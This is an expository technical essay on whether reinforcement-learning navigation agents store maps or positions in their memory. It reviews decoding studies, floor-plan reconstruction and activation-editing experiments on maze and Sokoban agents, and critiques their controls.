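In a branching maze, no set of vectors can make the straight-line distances between vectors exactly equal to walking distances. Suppose three corridors, each 10 m long, meet at a junction. The ends of any two corridors are 20 m apart on foot, and the junction is 10 m from both. If the vectors reproduced these distances exactly, the junction's vector would have to be the midpoint between the vectors for the first and second ends, and also between those for the first and third ends. The second and third ends would then have the same vector, although they are 20 m apart. A network trained on such a maze can only approximate the walking distances, and the approximation it learns can depend on which distances its training emphasises.

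### How the time horizon changes the fit

In *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (September 2026), Kong, Sun and colleagues trained a network on data from an agent that wandered through a maze at random. The network represents each place with a vector that depends on a time horizon τ. For each horizon, it learned to distinguish random pairs of states from pairs exactly τ steps apart. The resulting score G estimates the logarithm of how many times more likely the agent is to be at y when it was at x τ steps earlier than it is to be at y overall.

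Kong and colleagues analysed what the ideal score contains. They first treated the random walk as continuous diffusion and let the horizon shrink towards zero:

$$\lim_{\tau \to 0} -4\alpha\tau\, G(x, y, \tau) = d_{\text{walk}}(x, y)^2$$

Here α describes how fast the walk spreads and d_walk is the length of the shortest walkable path. At short horizons, a place just behind a wall therefore scores lower than one that is farther away in a straight line but easier to reach.

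At longer horizons, the score reflects which regions connect easily. In the exact formula for a finite maze, it is a sum of spatial patterns:

$$G(x, y, \tau) = \log\Big[1 + \sum_{j \ge 2} \lambda_j^{\tau}\, u_j(x)\, u_j(y)\Big]$$

Each pattern u_j fades at a rate that depends on λ_j. Suppose two rooms share a narrow doorway. A pattern that distinguishes corners within a room might have λ = 0.9, while one that distinguishes the two rooms has λ = 0.999. After 100 steps, the first has shrunk to less than 0.01% of its original strength, but the second is still at 90%. We can then tell from the score which room the agent started in, but almost nothing about which corner. After 5,000 steps, the second pattern has faded to below 1%.

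The trained vectors changed in a similar way. For a large maze, Kong and colleagues calculated rank correlations between vector distance and walking distance, separately for near pairs (at most eight steps apart) and far pairs:

| Horizon (steps) | Near pairs | Far pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| 4,096 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

With a horizon of one step, training only separates immediate neighbours from everything else. It does not directly push the network to place a location 20 steps away closer than one 60 steps away, and the correlation for far pairs is almost exactly zero. With a horizon of 256 steps, the network orders distant places very well but loses detail nearby. The correlation depends on both the horizon and the range of distances, so no single value could describe these vectors. The probe also does not include straight-line distance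 for comparison, so it cannot show how much of each correlation comes from walls and detours.

Kong and colleagues do not test whether averages of these vectors correspond to midpoints. Their planner predicts where each possible action would lead and chooses the one that most increases the score for the goal, either at the best single horizon or averaged over all horizons. With the best single horizon, it reached 97% of random goals in the large maze and 85% in a larger one, without any training on reward. An agent can therefore navigate with such vectors even if their averages do not correspond to midpoints.

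In these mazes, the network received either the agent's position or a picture from above. First-person views proved harder. In a simulated apartment, a planner that used both first-person images and position succeeded in 71% of episodes between distant corners, compared with 38% for random movement. A planner that received only the position kept turning on the spot and never arrived. Kong and colleagues note that one first-person view may not be enough to determine where the agent is, and suggest that using a history of views could reduce the need to supply its position.

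## What agents with memory store, and whether they use it

A sequence of views can settle questions that a single view leaves open, but Zhu and colleagues' agent keeps only its last four frames. At best, these show the four directions from one spot. An agent with a recurrent memory instead carries a vector h through the whole episode and recomputes it at every step from its previous value and the new observation o:

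$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

A common form is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It has a second vector, the cell state c, which changes by a simple rule:

$$c_t = \phi_t \odot c_{t-1} + \iota_t \odot g_t$$

Here g is new content, and φ and ι are gates, lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so φ controls how much old content stays and ι controls how much new content enters. If φ stays at 0.99 for an entry, 37% of its old content is left after 100 steps, compared with 90% if φ stays at 0.999. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) does much the same with a single vector.

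Such a memory could hold parts of the scene layout that the agent passed long ago and can no longer see. The limit on what it contains is no longer a single view but everything the agent has observed and done in the episode. If m is the layout and a stands for actions,

$$I(m; h_t) \le I(m;\, o_1, \dots, o_t,\, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

In a familiar room, an agent's information about the layout may come from its weights or its memory. Researchers can separate the two by testing the agent in a building it never visited in training. The weights can then contain only general facts about buildings, so anything specific to this one must have entered the memory during the episode.

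### Position decoding in early maze agents

In an early study of agents with memory, *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) used A3C to train agents in 3D mazes from first-person colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. The simplest agent had no memory, and another had one LSTM. The rest had two stacked LSTMs and also received their own velocity, last action and last reward.

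Some agents were also trained to predict depth from the colour image, or to detect whether they had been in a place before. These targets carry spatial information, so those agents' spatial knowledge did not come from reward alone.

To test whether the agent stored its location, Mirowski and colleagues divided each maze into 50 to 135 cells and trained a linear classifier to predict the agent's cell from its last LSTM layer. In one episode they plotted, the predictions were uncertain at first and became nearly certain as the agent gathered observations. Uncertainty jumped whenever the agent reached the goal and restarted from a random place. We would expect this pattern if the memory combined evidence from several views.

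One of the mazes was shaped like the letter I, with the goal hidden in one of its four arms. The goal stayed in place during an episode but moved between episodes. For each type of agent, the table gives the results of the single best one over 100 test episodes:

| Agent | Cells decoded correctly | Score | Time to first reach the goal | Time to reach it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 42.2% | 102 | 9.3 s | 9.0 s |
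| One LSTM | 87.8% | 203 | 15.3 s | 3.2 s |
| Two LSTMs, image layers predict depth, memory detects returns | 68.5% | 252 | 10.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Two LSTMs, memory predicts depth | 62.3% | 269 | 8.8 s | 2.5 s |
| Two LSTMs, all of these targets | 61.0% | 251 | 9.9 s | 2.5 s |

The agent with a decoding accuracy of 68.5% scored higher and got back to the goal sooner than the one with 87.8%. All the agents with memory returned to the goal much faster than they first found it, while the agent without memory hardly improved.

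Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the symmetry of the maze explains the mismatch. Opposite branches look almost identical, and the routes to diagonally opposite arms take the same sequence of moves. A t-SNE plot of the one-LSTM agent's memory had four clusters, one for each goal position. The plot for the agent that scored 68.5% had only two clusters, each combining a pair of diagonally opposite arms. That agent could choose its moves without distinguishing the two halves of the maze.

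The classifier may also have missed information in the better agent. It read only the last LSTM, and Mirowski and colleagues think the other LSTM supplied the position of the current goal. The two agents also differed in their inputs and training targets, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference in skill. It does show that the agent whose location is easier to decode isn't always the better navigator.

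In the other mazes, accuracy and score mostly rose together. In a small maze with a fixed goal, for example, accuracies of 64.3%, 88.6% and 95.4% went with scores of 84, 110 and 122. But the extra inputs and targets could have raised both. Each maze's walls also stayed the same throughout training and testing, so the agents could have stored the layout in their weights.

### Agents without vision

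Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, avoided that problem by testing agents in new buildings. They also removed vision so the agents could not navigate by landmarks. At each step, an agent receives the goal's coordinates relative to its starting point and its own noise-free position and heading. It can step forward 0.25 m, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 0.2 m of the goal. Its memory is a three-layer LSTM with 512 units per layer and two vectors for each layer, a total of 3,072 numbers.

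The agents trained for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings. They were rewarded for any reduction in walking distance to the goal, so the reward carried some information about walls, but neither the network nor the training required a map. In 18 other buildings, the agents reached 95.1% of goals with memory and almost none without it.

Their routes were moderately efficient. The usual measure is success weighted by path length, or SPL:

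$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(l_i, d_i)}$$

For episode i, S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, d is the length of the shortest path, and l is the length of the agent's path. The agents scored 62.9%. Wijmans and colleagues also programmed a simple rule that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits. Even when they told it which way to turn at each wall, it scored only 46%.

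The agents mostly walked along walls too. They had no collision sensor, but a step that moves the agent less than usual indicates a collision. A linear classifier applied to the agent's memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. A classifier using only ten of the 3,072 numbers in the memory reached 96%.

### Past positions and floor plans

Wijmans and colleagues decoded the agents' earlier positions from memory, because the agents receive their current position as an input and decoding it would reveal little. From the memory at a single time step, a nonlinear decoder predicted where the agent had been up to 256 steps before. At 100 steps back, its average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for a decoder given memories from unrelated episodes.

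The errors were larger for excursions, where the agent wandered off and came back, so the memory stores less information about these detours than about the rest of the path. Of 216 episodes that the researchers labelled by hand, 62% had at least one excursion, and the average excursion took 101 steps.

Another decoder drew a floor plan from the memory at the end of an episode. It marked each cell of a 96 by 96 grid as free or blocked, but only within 2.5 m of places the agent had been. Neither the agent nor the decoder had trained in the test buildings. Wijmans and colleagues scored the plans by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

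$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

The average was 32.5%. As a baseline, the researchers moved an untrained agent with random weights along the same paths and decoded its memory, which gave 12.5%. If the predicted and true regions are equal in size, they share about 49% of their area for the trained agent and 22% for the untrained one. The trained agent's plans were therefore rough, but much better than the baseline.

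Some of the floor plan comes from the decoder rather than the agent's memory. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor, a pattern it could only have learned from other buildings. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the memory alone is not enough to predict places the agent has not seen.

A stricter baseline would give the decoder the agent's true path and its collisions. The path shows where the floor is free and the collisions show where there are obstacles, so a decoder could draw a fair floor plan from these alone. Wijmans and colleagues do not report this comparison. Without it, we can't tell whether the agent's memory contains a layout or just a record of movements and collisions from which the decoder infers one.

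### A second agent inherits the memory

In another experiment, a first agent walked from a start S to a target T. A second agent then began at S with a copy of the first agent's final memory and had to reach T. The second agent had the same architecture but its own weights, which Wijmans and colleagues trained for this task without affecting the first agent.

Inheriting the first agent's memory raised the second agent's SPL by an estimated 13 points, which is a large gain. Second agents scored 85.0% with that memory and about 72% when they started with an empty memory or one from an untrained network. The first agent scored 62.9%, but comparing that with 85.0% exaggerates the value of the memory, partly because the second agent's test left out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent had failed. Without those failures, the first agent would have scored about 66%.

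The second agent cut out excursions instead of simply retracing the route, and did so far more than the agents in the two control conditions. In episodes where the first agent had taken an inefficient route, the second agent was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point of that route, and 0.55 m when it had to go back from T to S. Wijmans and colleagues take this as evidence that the memory includes guesses about floor the first agent never crossed. These distances are small, though, and an agent could cut a corner between two remembered points using only their coordinates, if no furniture happened to be in the way. The memory helped equally in both directions, which is evidence against it being a stored list of moves.

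The experiment shows that another network can learn to navigate using information in the first agent's final memory. The second agent acts as a decoder that outputs a path instead of a floor plan. The experiment does not show that the first agent used the same information, because that agent's episode was already over.

To test how much the first agent's behaviour depends on older observations, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt its memory at every step from only the last k observations. Its performance improved as k increased to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent walks 89 m on average. The agent had never trained with a shortened memory, which could have made the results worse. But agents trained with a limit of 256 steps also performed worse than those with no limit. The agents evidently use information from hundreds of steps ago, although this test does not show what that information is.

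### Agents with a depth camera

Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera. They could not repeat the inheritance test, because such agents already take nearly the shortest route, so a second agent could hardly improve on it.

| Memory that the decoder received | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent with a depth camera | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained agent with a depth camera | 42.9% | 53.1% |

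The two measures rank the two memories differently. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on free cells and the accuracy on blocked cells, so a decoder that gives the same answer everywhere gets 50%. IoU has no fixed chance level. If 43% of the cells are free, a decoder that marks every cell as free gets an IoU of 43%. The untrained agent's plans could therefore have a high IoU while containing almost no information about the building. The trained agent had the higher balanced accuracy, but at 61.8% its floor plans were still poor.

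Wijmans and colleagues call the result inconclusive and note that an agent with a camera might store something sparser than a floor plan. A graph of connected places would be enough if the camera supplied the details when the agent arrived at each one. The blind agents' balanced accuracy would also be useful, since their main results are based on IoU.

### Do maps form only when nothing easier works?

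Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that the difference arises because training produces maps only when the task has no easier solution. An agent with a depth camera can see the next doorway and head for it. A blind agent can't, so it has to keep a record of where it has been and what it has bumped into.

One of their own experiments fits this idea. They trained blind agents in a single building with a fixed coordinate system, so the same coordinates always referred to the same place. These agents took almost perfectly direct routes and did not follow walls, but they failed every time in new buildings. The weights had stored good routes for one building, so its layout no longer had to be held in memory. Zhu and colleagues' agent is in a similar situation, with a few goals in rooms that never change, and the conjecture would predict that it has no map either.

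The comparison between blind and sighted agents is weaker evidence because the two differed in their training buildings and networks as well as their sensors. A camera could also change the form of the stored information without reducing its amount, so that the same kind of decoder extracts less. A better test would be to train agents in the same buildings with depth cameras of different ranges, from zero to several metres. If the conjecture is right, floor plans should become harder to decode as the range grows.

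How useful memory is to an agent depends on its task as well as on whether it can see. Mirowski and colleagues' agents had cameras, but they needed memory to return to a goal that changed between episodes. A sighted agent that had to revisit many places in a new building might store much more of the building's layout than one that walks to a single goal and stops.

A hard task may also not be enough to make an agent store its position. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive in a simulated world of 96 by 96 cells, where an agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. The agents must find water and food, avoid predators and return to places that are long out of view, and those without a recurrent memory did much worse. But when the researchers trained agents by reward alone, their decoder recovered position from the memory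 no better than chance. It succeeded only for agents also trained to output their position relative to the start.

This shows that removing the obvious shortcuts from a task does not guarantee that reward will produce decodable spatial information. It does not refute the conjecture, because the agents trained by reward alone also performed worse in large arenas and may have learned an easier but less effective solution.

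### Decoding the past and the future

For the agents with the extra target, Simmons-Edler and colleagues decoded displacements in time. The memory is a GRU with 512 units. For each time offset Δ, positive or negative, they trained a linear decoder

$$\hat{Y}_{t+\Delta} = A h_t + b$$

to predict how far east or west and north or south the agent would be, or had been, Δ steps away. The decoders did better than chance for offsets of up to 50 to 100 steps in both directions. That was for displacement in this allocentric frame. In an egocentric frame, decoding stayed at chance.

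Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as the network preferring an allocentric frame, and compare it to a compass. A simpler explanation is that the extra target was itself allocentric, so training rewarded the network for making allocentric coordinates easy to extract, and the decoders then extracted them.

They also see the decoding of future positions as a sign of planning, but the agent's present position already predicts a good deal about where it will go. An agent 40 cells east of the centre has about 8 cells left in that direction and 88 in the other, so its later displacement will tend to be westward even without a plan. The baseline didn't account for this because it used only the average displacement. To show planning, the decoder would have to beat one that receives the agent's true position and recent movement.

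A further problem is that the decoders were tested on arenas they had already encountered. Each episode has its own arena, and the decoders trained on the first 75% of every episode and were tested on the last 25%. This split does keep neighbouring time steps in the same set, except at the boundary. But suppose an agent spends an episode walking a circuit between a lake and a herd of cows. Its memory will pass through similar states on each lap, with similar movements before and after. A decoder could learn these pairings on the early laps and repeat them on the last one, without any code for position that applies elsewhere.

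Simmons-Edler and colleagues partly answer this by training one decoder on many arenas at once. A linear decoder has only 1,026 adjustable numbers, too few to memorise a separate circuit for each one. Testing the decoder on arenas left out of its training, as Wijmans and colleagues did with buildings, would settle the question.

### Spatial units appear before good strategies

Decoding from a trained agent does not show when the spatial information appeared. Liu and Borisyuk (2024) tracked this information through training in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*. Their agents had to reach an invisible goal in a simple maze with a long route and a shortcut. A pink wall closed the shortcut in some episodes, and the probability that the shortcut was open stayed fixed throughout each agent's training.

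At 36 points in training, Liu and Borisyuk froze the network and ran 100 test episodes. For each of the 64 units in the recurrent layer, they drew a heatmap of its average activity across the maze. They measured how much activity varied within small patches of the heatmap. A low value means the unit responds similarly at neighbouring places.

This local variation fell sharply early in training, while the agents were learning the long route, and then levelled off. The agents kept getting better at using the shortcut long afterwards. When the shortcut was open, agents that had trained with it open in at least 30% of episodes ended up taking it nearly every time, and those that had trained with it open in 10% took it about half the time.

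Liu and Borisyuk conclude that spatially consistent activity is necessary for basic navigation but insufficient for advanced strategies. The timing supports the claim that it is insufficient. A correlation alone does not show that it is necessary, because better navigation could itself make the heatmaps smoother. An agent that has learned a route crosses each place in much the same direction each time, so even a unit that responds only to the current view will look consistent there. Running each frozen network along the same set of paths would remove this effect.

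Below the long wall, the agent is often in a similar position whether it is about to take the shortcut or the long way round. The recurrent layer's activity in these two situations kept growing more different during training, as shortcut use increased. The layer therefore came to reflect the agent's route as well as its location.

In an earlier study of a simulated water maze, *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) found that agents with more direction-tuned units used direct routes more often. The relation was weaker for location-tuned units. If that holds more widely, location coding may be a poor predictor of how well an agent navigates.

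### What it means to use stored information

All these results concern what a memory contains. An agent uses a stored quantity if changing that quantity, and as little else as possible, changes its behaviour in the way that the new value predicts. Suppose the memory h contains a quantity with the value q, and a researcher edits it to h′, which contains q′ instead. The agent uses the quantity if

$$\pi(a \mid h') \approx \pi(a \mid h_{q'}),$$

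where h with the subscript q′ is the memory that the network would have produced if the value had really been q′.

Two imaginary agents show why decoding cannot replace such a test. Both walk back and forth in a corridor 5 m long, and both store their position and whether they have just hit a wall. One turns round when its stored position reaches 5 m, and the other when it hits the wall. Their paths and memories are identical, so every decoder will give the same results for both. But if a researcher sets the stored position to 5 m when the agents are at 2 m, the first turns round and the second walks on.

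The definition has to include the prediction because adding noise to a memory makes almost any agent worse, which shows only that the agent needs something in it. An edit that sends the agent to a place the experimenter chose beforehand is much harder to explain unless the agent uses the stored quantity. The experiment also needs a control edit that disturbs the network about as much but leaves that quantity unchanged.

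### Swapping whole memory states

Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, ran interventions on an agent with a 128-unit GRU. The agent navigates random 10-by-10 mazes and sees only the 3-by-3 cells around it. Whenever it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact, so it can improve its route with each attempt. Li and Liu trained it with an evolutionary method that favours networks whose last successful path is short.

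They first looked for the parts of the memory that vary with the agent's behaviour. They turned each path into a greyscale image of 21 by 21 pixels, bright along the path and darker away from it. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find pairs of weighted sums, one of the memory's numbers and one of the pixels, that correlate as strongly as possible. The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.8.

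For the intervention, Li and Liu took a memory state belonging to the best route through a maze and inserted it into the agent. They measured how many steps the agent needed to settle on a successful route:

| Memory state | Typical steps to settle on a route |
|---|---|
| Normal run | About 250 |
| Insert the state for the best route | About 50 |
| Insert it, but randomise all except the high-correlation dimensions | About 50 |
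| Insert it, but randomise the high-correlation dimensions | About 250 |

The inserted state clearly affects behaviour, and this effect depends on the dimensions that correlate with the path images. Without them, the agent lost only the benefit of the inserted state and was as fast as in a normal run. According to the paper's introduction, disturbing these dimensions doubles path length and halves the success rate, but the step counts do not show such damage.

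Swapping a whole state does not isolate spatial content. The state comes from a network that has already converged on the best route, so it contains everything that distinguishes that network from one new to the maze. This could be a layout of the maze, but a list of moves would work equally well. Restricting the swap to the high-correlation dimensions narrows the possibilities less than it may seem, because the images that defined those dimensions depict the agent's own paths and show no walls except those the agent had to walk around.

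A small change to Li and Liu's method could distinguish the two explanations. After inserting the state, a researcher could place the agent in a different cell. If the state contains a layout, the agent should take a good route from there, but if it contains a list of moves, the agent should repeat the old moves and walk into obstacles. Inserting a state from a different maze would be a useful control, since any remaining benefit could not come from the layout of the current maze.

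### Moving a goal inside a maze-solving network

A much narrower edit can redirect an agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a mouse to cheese in random mazes. The network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, and the trained agent sometimes heads there even when the cheese is elsewhere.

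The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 that are active where the cheese is. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those the network had computed for another maze, then checked the most probable action at a junction where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. Over 200 mazes, that action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

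The 11% is a control that measures how much the swap disturbs the agent for reasons unrelated to the cheese's position. Li and Liu's experiment lacks this control. The 40% should not be compared with 100%, because the same move at a junction is often right for both cheese positions, and the agent sometimes ignores the cheese.

Mini and colleagues also changed a single activation out of 32,768. They set one entry in one of the 11 channels to 5.5, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path to it:

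$$\bar{p} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average probability of each step on the path to the target square was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. An agent with a 0.647 chance of taking the right step every time would complete a ten-step path without deviating only 1.3% of the time, so control was far from complete. The averages also include target squares on the way to the top right corner, which the agent would probably have passed through without any edit. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's position.

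This experiment meets the definition of use better than the others. Mini and colleagues chose the new goal beforehand, changed very little, and had a control for the swaps. But it shows only that the agent uses a goal's position, not that it uses a layout. The edit was also easy to design because convolution keeps activations arranged like the picture. A vector of 512 numbers like the one in Zhu and colleagues' agent has no entry that corresponds to a place in the room.

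### Changing a plan in Sokoban

The Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues has a recurrent memory that is also laid out as a grid. Each of its three LSTM layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the agent updates the layers three times before each move.

The linear decoders that read planned box pushes from these numbers also suggest how to edit them. A decoder gives each direction k a score, the product of a weight vector w and the square's activations g. Adding a multiple of the weight vector raises that score by a known amount:

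$$w_k^\top (g + \alpha w_k) = w_k^\top g + \alpha \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

If the agent uses the plan, it should now push the box in the new direction. Bush and colleagues steered their agent by editing such plans, and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a similar result for a network of the same type. In that second study, changing the future direction of boxes affected behaviour more than changing any other quantity that the decoders predicted.

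The two studies differ over how the plan arises. Bush and colleagues describe a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, extending several parts of the plan at once. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports very limited evidence of search, and no sign that the network holds several complete plans and compares them. The later *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies individual memory channels that represent the plan, so researchers can read the plan without training a decoder. It also analyses the convolutional weights that build the plan.

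In this game, the agent sees the whole board at every step, so it doesn't need to store the layout in memory. The interventions changed what the agent was going to do with the boxes and left the positions of the walls unchanged.

### Editing a location or a layout

The same kind of edit would be possible for location in Zhu and colleagues' agent. If a linear decoder ŷ = Wh + b recovers the location, the smallest change to the vector that moves the decoded location by δ is

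$$h' = h + W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} \delta.$$

At the layer that Muryy and colleagues read, however, this test could not work. The agent's action scores are an affine function of that layer, s = Uh + k, so the edit changes them by

$$s' - s = U W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} \delta.$$

Because the right-hand side does not contain h, moving the decoded location 1 m north would add the same amounts to the four scores in every context, regardless of the goal or camera orientation. A real shift of 1 m requires a left turn in some contexts and no change of action in others. A researcher would have to edit the fusion layer instead, where nonlinear layers still lie between the vector and the actions.

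The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues would be better for testing whether an agent uses a stored layout, because they can't check their memory against a view. A researcher could make two copies of a building that differ only in whether one doorway is open, and lead the agent along the same path in both. The agent would try the doorway, pass through in one copy and hit an obstacle in the other, and then return to a common point. The researcher would then swap the two memories and give the agent a goal beyond the doorway. If the agent uses a stored layout, it should detour around the open doorway in one copy and walk into the closed one in the other. As a control, the researcher could swap memories from two buildings that differ only in a doorway far from any sensible route, which should leave the agent's path almost unchanged.
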